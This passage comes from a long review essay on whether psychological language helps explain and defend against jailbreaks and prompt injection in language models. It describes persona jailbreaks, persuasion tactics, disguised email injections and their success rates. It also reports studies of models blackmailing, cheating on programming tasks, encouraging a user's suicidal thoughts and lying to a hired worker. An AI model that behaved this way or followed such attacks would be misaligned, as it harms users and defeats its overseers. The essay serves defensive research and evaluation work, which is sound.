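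The problem grows when a researcher tests many traits against many attack families. Five traits and five attack families make 25 correlations. Even if no trait were related to any attack family, and the 25 tests were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level. With ten models, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, so a chance finding would also look strong.

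Thirty model versions from five developers share much of their training, so they may amount to far fewer than thirty independent data points. Default personality scores also vary little between models. In Fitz and colleagues' data, agreeableness was between 4.03 and 4.15 for four of the five models, and noise can easily hide differences that small. Giving one model thirty personas would produce more data and more variation, but it would measure the effect of personas again.

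### A test on unseen attacks

A personality score would be most useful if it predicted failures under attacks that the tester hasn't tried, including ones nobody has invented yet. To test this, researchers could give the questionnaire, in several formats and orders, to each of about 60 models from as many developers as possible, all without an assigned persona. They would discard traits whose scores changed with the format and publish their predictions before attacking the models.

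The researchers would then divide the attack families into two groups. They would use the first group, the known attacks, to fit the prediction, and keep the second hidden until the predictions were final. The hidden group should contain whole families, because failures on reworded versions of known attacks would be too easy to predict. They would test every model on the attacks under the same conditions.

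To test whether the trait scores help, researchers would compare two forecasts of the hidden failure rates. The first would use only a model's capability, its failure rate on plain requests, and its results on the known attacks. The second would add the trait scores. Researchers would fit both forecasts on models from some developers and test them on models from the others. If the first forecast were off by 8 percentage points on average, the questionnaire would be useful if adding its scores cut that error to 5 points. It would be useless if the error only fell to 7.9, even if the scores correlated with failure.

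Two further checks would guard against a false positive. Shuffling the trait scores among the models should remove the improvement. The scores should also predict which families a model is weak against, not only its overall failure rate.

The questionnaire also has to be worth the queries it uses. One pass through the 300-item version that Fitz and colleagues used takes 300 queries when each item is a separate prompt. With 280 queries, a tester could make 40 pilot attempts with each of seven attack families and get a rough failure rate for each.

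## What inside a model could produce human-like weaknesses?

A model can respond to flattery or claimed authority much as a person would, even if the cause is nothing like the human one. Researchers have looked for causes in how developers train models, in the concepts that models learn from human writing, and in how a model calculates the weight to give earlier words. A single failure may have more than one of these causes.

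### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the two mechanisms that NIST lists, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Neither involves psychology.

Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write an instruction that makes these objectives conflict. In one test, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 style rules that left little room for a refusal, and it answered requests it would normally decline. When they reversed the rules, it gave no harmful answers to any request in the test set, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text.

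Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. For example, a model may learn from internet text to read an unusual encoding, while its safety training contains no encoded requests. Attacks based on the two mechanisms succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now obsolete. They succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming.

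Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. A larger model still has conflicting goals, and it may gain new abilities faster than its developer extends the safety training. Later evidence is mixed. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models failed less often, though developers may also have given those models more safety training. OpenAI's newer reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, is meant to remove the conflict between goals from the training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time, which supports the idea that safety training covers a model's abilities unevenly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines both mechanisms, but says that researchers still don't understand well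 why particular attacks work.

Both mechanisms can partly explain why persuasion works. A claimed credential makes a harmful request look more like the legitimate ones the model learned to answer. But competing objectives can explain almost any successful attack after the fact, because one can always say that the goal of being helpful outweighed the others. To predict which cue will work on which model, a researcher would need to measure the strength of each goal separately from the attack's result.

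### How researchers find a concept inside a model

While a model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. To find it, they average the lists from replies that show the trait and subtract the average from replies that don't. If the lists had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), so a higher first number would mean more of the trait. A new reply at (2.5, 4) would show more of it than one at (1.2, 4).

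This shows only that the numbers and the trait are correlated. Researchers test for a causal effect by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. If adding it makes replies show more of the trait and subtracting it makes them show less, the direction influences behaviour. But steering can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so it doesn't prove that the direction causes the same behaviour without steering.

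Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 to find "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that they can extract a vector automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. Developers can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress unwanted changes from further training. The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. A persona vector measures a trait from a model's internal activity instead of its self-description, so it avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. However, it still has to predict failures to be useful in a vulnerability profile.

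### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested a direction of this kind against jailbreaks. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most.

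That direction was very similar in all three models. Professional characters such as consultants and reviewers were near one end, and fantastical characters were near the other. The default persona was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant axis" as the model's average activity in its default persona minus its average activity across the characters.

They next tried jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. These succeeded on 65.3% to 88.5% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the same questions without one. Steering the model towards the Assistant end greatly reduced the harmful replies, and steering it the other way increased them slightly.

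Because constant steering can make a model less useful, Lu and colleagues also developed "activation capping", which acts only when the model moves too far from its default. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's current activity, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h·v is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ at 2, a position of 3 stays unchanged, while a position of 0.5 moves up to 2. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

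If the original success rates fell by 60%, roughly 26% to 35% of these attacks would still succeed. The researchers also chose the best of many settings, which tends to overstate the benefit. Every attack in this test worked by changing the persona, which is what capping limits, so the result doesn't show that capping would stop other kinds of attack.

Models also moved along the axis when nobody was attacking them. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced the harm.

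The model's position after one reply also helped predict how often it would answer a harmful question next. The correlation between distance from the Assistant end and harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character mattered too, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant end but the demon gave more harmful replies. The correlation is better evidence of predictive validity than any questionnaire score has provided, although it comes from comparing personas within a model, not different models.

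### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". To get a vector for each word, they averaged the model's activity over that word's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. To check that the vectors tracked meaning rather than wording, they varied only the dose in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller. The activity of the vectors changed as the dose became dangerous.

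They then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

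The vectors also affected behavior that matters for security. More "desperate" activity, or less "calm" activity, made the model more likely to commit blackmail in a simulated scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. The Decoder reports that during a task with an unrealistic time limit, "desperate" activity rose after each failed attempt. It also reports that the blackmail test used an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the released version rarely behaves this way.

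These results suggest how a human-like weakness to urgency could arise. Pressure might activate a concept of desperation that the model learned from human writing, which might make the model more likely to take a shortcut. But the experiments tested a model facing a difficult task, and nobody has shown that an attacker's false deadline works the same way. Researchers could test this by checking whether a false deadline raises "desperate" activity and whether suppressing that activity removes any extra compliance the deadline causes.

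Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. They found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, a fictional character and the assistant. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion helps predict the next words, whereas a person's sadness usually lasts from one sentence to the next. The researchers did not find a lasting emotional state in the model, but acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

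*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In people, emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's vectors only influence what it writes. Human emotions also vary in how they appear in the brain, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent. This objection is about whether to call the vectors emotions, so a tester can still use one that predicts cheating.

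### The persona selection hypothesis

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a broader explanation of why assistants resemble people. A model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, because predicting what people write requires some representation of their goals and feelings. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this hypothesis, users mostly interact with that character, and it is reasonable to describe its traits in psychological terms even if the underlying program has no such traits.

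The hypothesis predicts how training on one task will affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. When a model learns to give a certain reply, it should become more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Suppose a model initially gives a 2% probability to its character being malicious and 98% to its being honest and competent. A malicious programmer inserts a security flaw half the time, an honest one 1% of the time. After one flawed program, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to about 50%:

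(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51.

If the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps for a lesson, both kinds of programmer would write one 90% of the time, so the probability of malice would stay at 2%.

Real training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but experiments show the same pattern. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't requested also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

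Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the hypothesis. This is a weak test, because training text contains so many characters that almost any behaviour resembles one of them. Marks and colleagues admit it's often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their view, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

If the hypothesis is right, a cue in an attack should work if it would sway the kind of person the Assistant resembles, or if it makes the model act as someone else. This fits the success of persona jailbreaks and many of the persuasion results, but it fits less well with the door-in-the-face technique, which raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. The Assistant could be a different character in each model, but to make a useful prediction, researchers would have to specify how the characters differ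 before the test.

The papers on the Assistant axis, emotion concepts and persona selection come from overlapping teams, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is an author of all three. Confirmation by an independent group would therefore strengthen the evidence considerably.

### Failures with no human parallel

Some attacks work on models but would not persuade people. The strings of characters that researchers compute from a model's gradients look like nonsense, yet they can make a model comply. The encoded requests that Wei and colleagues used do not use flattery, authority or urgency, and a person who could read the encoding would recognise the request as harmful.

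These failures show that a profile built only from human weaknesses would be incomplete, but they don't show that every failure has a non-human cause. The program has to recognise a request as harmful before the character it plays can object, and encoding the request may prevent that recognition. A claimed credential could instead change how the character responds to a request that the program has interpreted correctly.

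### A formula for when a conversation tips

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, explain drift into bad output without psychological terms. Their 2025 paper, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, gives an exact formula for one small component of a model. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, which they published in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, extends this to an approximate formula for a whole model.

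The component is an attention head, which sets how much weight each earlier part of a text gets when the model generates what comes next. It computes these weights using dot products, which multiply the matching numbers in two lists and add the results. Johnson and Huo represent good output by a vector B and bad output by a vector D. The head combines the earlier text into a weighted average, and the model produces whichever kind of output has the larger dot product with that average.

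Each good answer joins the text that the head weighs next. A good answer can have a larger dot product with D than with B, because the size of a dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Every good answer then moves the model a little closer to a bad one. The number of good answers before the first bad one is

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)],

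rounded up, with a minimum of zero. The sum runs over each earlier part P of the conversation, and T is a constant set by the model's design.

The top line measures how strongly the conversation so far favours good output, and the bottom line measures how much of that advantage each good answer uses up. In one of the paper's illustrations, with T set to 1, the conversation contributes 0.02 and each good answer uses up 0.15. The result is 0.14, so the output tips after one good answer. If the user's content had pointed away from D, the conversation would have contributed 0.51 and the output would have tipped after four. In the formula, a message whose dot products with B and D are equal has no effect. Neural Intel Podcast's *AI Jekyll-Hyde Tipping Point Formula* reports that the 2025 study found no significant effect of politeness.

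The order of questions can also matter. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes how GPT-2 gave acceptable answers when a question about vaccines came first in a series and worrying ones when it came last.

The February 2026 preprint tested the formula on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases (89%). Always predicting that the output would tip immediately was right in 13 (72%). The preprint's p-value of 0.0007 compares the formula with a coin flip, not with this simple rule. Even if the formula was right in all 13 cases where the rule was, its three extra successes could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The cases also weren't independent, because they came from giving the same few prompts to six similar models.

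The published version added a seventh model. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, while Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of 19. The smaller total may leave out two borderline cases, as one of the preprint's counts did. The formula works worst when several kinds of answer compete or when meaning depends on a negation. For example, a model's internal numbers for a sentence denying that the Earth is flat are close to those for a sentence asserting it.

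The preprint's check of whole sentences counted incorrect, off-topic and garbled text as "bad", along with harmful text. Models as small as GPT-2 often drift into incoherence, so some of the tipping into "bad" output may have been ordinary rambling.

Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the evidence is weak. Johnson replied that the tested models have the same basic design as leading systems. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (July 2026) had already extended the comparison to models with up to 12 billion parameters. Outsiders can't test the formula on ChatGPT or Claude because it uses internal numbers that only the developers can access.

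Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, argue against the view that more training can fix the problem. They point out that GPT-2, which has no safety training, tips, and that leading models with safety training still do. But this shows only that training doesn't prevent every failure, and it can still make failures much rarer. In their February preprint, they accept that training could stop a model from tipping on a given subject by moving B and D far enough apart. The model could then still tip on a new subject, which is close to what Wei and colleagues mean by uneven coverage.

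### Where the explanations differ

| Explanation | What it predicts best | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Compliance when an instruction leaves no room to refuse | Effects of a compliment or shared identity |
| Uneven coverage | Failures with encodings and unfamiliar formats | Failures on plain requests that safety training covered |
| Human-like concepts and characters | Effects of credentials, role play and emotional conversations | Effects of nonsense strings |
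| Tipping formula | Effects of the order and content of earlier messages | Negation, and differences due to safety training |

If a failure comes only from a gap in coverage, training on examples from that gap should fix it and change little else. If training instead changes the model's persona, the effects should spread to unrelated tasks. The insecure-code experiments support persona selection on this point, at least for training that makes a model worse.

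The explanations also differ on what happens inside a model when an encoded request succeeds. If the attack works by changing the persona, the model should move away from the Assistant end of the axis before it complies. If the attack exploits a gap in coverage, the model could give a harmful answer while still at the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues rarely saw harmful answers from models at that end, but they used plain-language questions and assigned roles, so their data don't show which explanation is right for encoded requests.

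Long conversations are harder to explain. The tipping formula adds up contributions from the whole conversation, but Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. That message predicted the model's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The latest message can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nicholls and colleagues found that after a longer history, the same last message got riskier replies from GPT-4o and safer ones from Claude Opus 4.5. The tipping formula allows earlier messages to push two models in opposite directions, but using it to predict each model's direction would have required access to the model's internal numbers.

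## Is psychological language sound security practice or a misleading analogy?

Psychological language helps testers invent attacks, but it is much less reliable for explaining why an attack worked or deciding how to fix the weakness. Its supporters mostly have the first use in mind and its critics the other two, so they disagree less than they seem to. They still dispute whether a label such as "deferential" predicts anything beyond the test that produced it, and whether such labels lead defenders to train a better character into a model when they should limit what the model can do.

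### The case for psychological language

Robert Hart's (2026) column in The Verge, *Hackers are learning to exploit chatbot 'personalities'*, has the subheading "AI can't feel, but the best hackers pretend it can". Hart calls the usual objection to psychological language selective, because people say that software has "memory" and that stains are "stubborn", and nobody accuses them of confusion about minds.

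Psychological language also suggests tests that an engineer might miss. Someone who thinks of a model only as software will try malformed inputs and strange encodings, but may not think of asking for something outrageous and then retreating to a smaller request. Jordan took that tactic from psychology and found that it worked on some models. Automated searches still need such ideas, because in most of them a person chooses the attack styles or the axes of the map.

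*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more general defence by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It is often easier to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its code. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour. Someone who takes this stance makes no claim about what the system is really like, so the system's lack of feelings is not an objection to using it.

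Predicting models' behavior poorly would be an objection to psychological language, and its record so far is mixed. Cialdini's principles raised compliance on every newer model Meincke and colleagues tested, as a psychologist would have expected, but Jordan's tactic backfired on some models. A tester can't assume a model will react as a person would, and has to check each tactic on each model.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play, which offers another way to use psychological words without claiming that the model has a mind. A tester can say that the character is anxious to please without saying the same of the program that produces the character.

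This defence also limits what the tester can conclude. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle offstage. A weakness found in one role may therefore be absent in another, so the tester has to report which system prompt and persona the model had.

### Social engineering and limits on agents

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving away access or information. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the comparison to guide the design of agents.

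Early injections could be bare commands on a web page. As models became better at ignoring these, attackers began to disguise their instructions as ordinary business. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that imitated a routine office email. It worked 50% of the time in a test with one particular user request. OpenAI says filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

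Companies have the same problem with employees who deal with the public. Customer service workers sometimes believe false stories, so companies limit the refunds any worker can give. OpenAI applies this idea by looking for places where an attacker could both influence the agent and exploit something it can do, such as sending data to an outsider. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a safeguard is meant to detect this and either ask the user to confirm or block the transfer.

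Such limits can reduce losses even if the agent remains as easy to fool. Suppose a refund agent receives 10,000 dishonest claims, approves 1% of them and pays $500 each time, so the company loses $50,000. Training that halves the agent's error rate would save $25,000, while a cap of $20 per refund would save $48,000.

This supports using limits, but the human comparison can make them too weak. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation and to implement them. But a software agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a person could, and an attacker can repeat whatever worked. If an attacker finds a story that works half the time and sends it 100,000 times, the company can lose $1 million even with the $20 cap. It also needs a limit on total refunds, which it might never have needed for one employee.

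### Does the comparison excuse the developer?

OpenAI had made a similar comparison in December 2025, saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. People fall for scams because they are inattentive, trusting or in a hurry, and a company can train them, whereas a language model fails because its architecture doesn't reliably separate the user's instructions from an attacker's, which only the developer can fix. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

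The complaint had some basis. As The Decoder notes, OpenAI's advice at the time included asking users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The March 2026 guidance puts more of the work on the product, although confirmation requests still rely on the user to notice a problem.

But the contrast between people and models is overstated. Companies don't rely on training alone for their employees either, so they add controls such as refund limits. If the comparison includes these controls, it gives developers more measures to apply.

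The strongest security objection to psychological language is that it leads defenders to improve a model's character instead of tightening its permissions. OpenAI's statements show that it can lead them to do both. In December, OpenAI said it wanted an agent that users could trust like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", which is a goal about character. In March, it credited safety training with stopping most of the attacks it knew of, but also argued for limits that hold when the training fails.

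The two accounts lead to different predictions about more capable models. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person could. If the weakness lies in the architecture, greater intelligence might help much less. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak and uncertain relation between capability and resistance, which fits either account.

### Technical analogies can mislead too

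In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an analogy that involves no psychology. In a post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison "dangerous".

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, a vulnerable program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as an instruction.

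Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, because the model treats a stranger's text as a command, but David C argues that it may never have an equally complete fix. His reason is that a language model has no internal division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from all the text so far. Developers who accept the comparison will expect a complete fix, but labelling outside material or training the model to give it less weight only makes attacks harder. He warns readers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

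The comparison with SQL injection is a reasonable warning about adopting generative AI, although it is a poor guide to fixing the problem. Many websites used SQL before their developers had dealt with injection, and a decade of breaches followed. David C fears that developers are now repeating this pattern with generative AI.

His preferred term is "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Developers can normally fix such a program, but "inherently" suggests that they can't fully fix a language model's confusion. The term is still partly a human metaphor, since a deputy is an official, but it draws attention to what an attacker could do with the deputy's powers.

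It also leads to a stricter rule than the comparison with employees does. David C endorses a proposal, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should keep only the privileges that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool the stranger couldn't use, whereas a clerk who opens a stranger's letter keeps their usual access.

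David C and OpenAI start from different comparisons, but both recommend limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. These limits are justified if some attacks will succeed, as both assume. The best evidence for that assumption is the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which support the recommendation whether or not models resemble people.

### Names that assume what they should show

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) made a more general objection in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, where he criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, although the name only describes what the programmer hoped the code would do.

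Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the objection to modern AI. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), gives her example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally call this "reading" and then assume that the program does what a human reader does. Mitchell considers analogies central to intelligence, but she objects to using them to credit a program with abilities it hasn't shown.

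The same objection applies to Mindgard's "verification appetite". The name implies a lasting disposition to check claims across many situations, but one kind of test shows only how often the model acted on unchecked claims in that test. If the tester replaces the name with a code such as "D6", the measured rate stays the same, but any prediction about other situations needs separate evidence.

This also answers Hart's point about memory and stubborn stains. Computer memory has a technical definition, and nobody concludes from the word "stubborn" that a stain can be persuaded. These metaphors are harmless because people don't draw conclusions from the words' human meanings. Security labels are riskier because people do draw such conclusions, as when a developer decides that a model needs more self-confidence. Hart is right that using a human word isn't a mistake in itself, but each conclusion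 someone draws from it still needs support.

Neutral replacements for psychological terms are hard to find. Freire and colleagues discuss "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a model. The word suggests that the model perceived reality and then lost touch with it. Critics have proposed "mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user, as well as "confabulation" and "bullshit". These words carry assumptions too, and "confabulation" is itself a term from psychology.

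Many models write intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before an answer, but this text may not show why an attack worked. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models switched to an answer that the researchers had hinted at, and often left the hint out of their chain of thought. If the text mentions trust in an official, a tester would do better to remove the official from the prompt and see whether compliance falls than to assume that trust explains the attack's success.

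Word choice can also affect people's judgments. Freire and colleagues cite evidence that calling an AI system an agent rather than an instrument changes how people divide blame between the system and its makers. In another study they describe, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with emotions were slightly less likely to. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that calling an agent a "security-aware colleague" may create more misplaced trust than calling it anxious.

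### Does a human frame narrow the search?

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that comparisons with people have limited the questions researchers ask. They first measured how common such comparisons are. Their method hides a term such as "the model" in a sentence and has another language model estimate which pronoun belongs there. The score is

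A = log[(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 30% and "it" gets 10%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as human-like. The share of computer science abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

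These figures measure how common the wording is, not whether it does harm. An abstract counts if a single sentence scores above zero, and the study doesn't test whether researchers who write this way consider fewer ideas. Ibrahim and Cheng support that claim only with examples, two of which matter for security.

Tests designed for people can miss failures that only a language model would have. Because models learn by predicting the next word, they can do worse on tasks and answers that are rare in their training text. A tester could therefore vary how common a request's wording or format is and see whether refusals become less reliable, an idea that wouldn't come from any theory of persuasion.

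The second is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Developers who treat it as a character flaw may try to fix it by instructing the model to be independent. Ibrahim and Cheng point to work that starts instead from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning. On that approach, sycophancy is related to other failures, and one remedy might work for several of them.

A tester can use both kinds of idea, as Ibrahim and Cheng themselves recommend. They credit human comparisons with helping to inspire some of the field's main advances, including training models to follow instructions. But testers have a limited number of attempts, and one who divided them all among Mindgard's six psychometric dimensions would never try unusual encodings. A profile needs some attack families based on how the model works and some based on how people behave.

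### Lessons from Washoe and Nim

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to how researchers collect and interpret evidence about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

At first, those attempts seemed very successful. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. After Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

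Summerfield and colleagues see four problems in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing, and nobody has published the full transcript.

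Control conditions can change how researchers interpret a result. In one study, models told to answer dangerous questions incorrectly did so. This might show that they can hide knowledge, but it might equally show that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest replacing a sinister scenario with a mundane one. For example, a model might waver between an order to shut down and an order to finish its task. If it also wavers when told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, the first result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive.

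Some of the evidence for psychological weaknesses has the same problems. Heaton wrote ChatGPT's "confession" himself, which is close to what Nim's trainers did. Mindgard's success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a single case with no published failure rate. Meincke and colleagues used large samples and controls, so the criticism about anecdotes doesn't apply to them. But their word "parahuman" is open to the fourth criticism, because their controls don't rule out simpler explanations of the compliance.

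A red teamer could object that one success is enough, because an attacker needs only one. One success is enough for a developer to start repairs, but it doesn't show that flattery, for example, had anything to do with the result. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a similar objection and compare the case to a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out, since one bad call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake.

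The comparison with apes is also an analogy, and it has limits. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI capabilities are growing fast, and that waiting for every possible control could delay a warning until it was much less useful.

### One finding in two vocabularies

Restating a psychological claim as a description of behaviour shows how much of the claim the data support. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a paper whose title claims that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". In its experiments, models read transcripts of conversations and judged, more accurately than chance, which ones came from an evaluation. That task does not require a model to know whether it is being evaluated itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is.

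The first study by Meincke and colleagues allows a fuller comparison. In psychological terms, one of its findings is:

> GPT-4o mini defers to authority.

In behavioural terms, the same finding is:

A judge model scored the replies from 1,000 runs of each prompt. By its count, GPT-4o mini complied with a request for an insult 72.4% of the time when the prompt invoked an authority, and 31.9% of the time when a matched prompt did not. For a request to explain how to make a regulated drug, the rates were 95.2% and 4.7%.

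The second version shows that the evidence comes from two pairs of prompts, one old model and an automated judge. It also shows that the effect was about 41 percentage points for one request and 91 for the other, a difference that the word "defers" does not convey.

The behavioural version also leaves open which part of the prompt mattered. The phrase "defers to authority" presupposes that it was the authority. Someone who starts from the behavioural version is more likely to think of a control like Hu and Qu's, which kept the claims and removed the experts.

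But the behavioural version doesn't predict what would happen with a different prompt. The psychological version implies that other experts and officials should work too, that a more senior figure should work better, and that expertise in an irrelevant field should work less well. These predictions may be wrong, but a tester can use them to decide what to try next.

A third version keeps most of the predictions without mentioning deference:

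> Compliance rises when a prompt attributes a request to someone with relevant expertise, and rises further as the claimed expertise increases.

The third version goes beyond the data, but a tester can check it directly. It still doesn't connect to other situations. "Deference" would link this result to the shopping agents that paid more to businesses with false awards, whereas the third version gives no reason to expect the two behaviors to go together. A tester could find out whether they do, but might not think to check without the psychological word.

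### What would justify each use

The four uses of psychology need different amounts of evidence. Borrowing a statistical formula needs the least, because the tester only has to show that the data meet the formula's assumptions. Cohen's kappa, for example, assumes that two judges label the same responses independently. Two judge models that share training data may violate this assumption by making the same mistakes.

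Borrowing a tactic from psychology is justified if it finds failures that other methods miss in the same number of attempts. The tactic has to beat both a matched control and the same number of plain requests, which several of Meincke's tactics might not have done. The comparison by Panfilov and colleagues comes closest to this test. Persuasion tactics succeeded against the more robust targets in that study, which is a reason to keep testing with these tactics, regardless of why they work.

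Testers can justify describing a model by a trait only if they have a stable score for it that improves predictions of failure under unseen attacks. No personality questionnaire has yet produced such a score. Until one does, reports can state how often the model failed and under what conditions, and use trait names only as headings for groups of results.

Causal claims need the most evidence. To say that a model complied because it trusted an official, a researcher would first have to rule out simpler explanations with controls. The researcher would then have to find a pattern of activity inside the model that rises when the official appears, and show that suppressing it reduces the extra compliance. Suppressing it should also leave unrelated attacks, such as encoded requests, about as successful as before. The steering experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues did not test an attacker's cues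 in this way.

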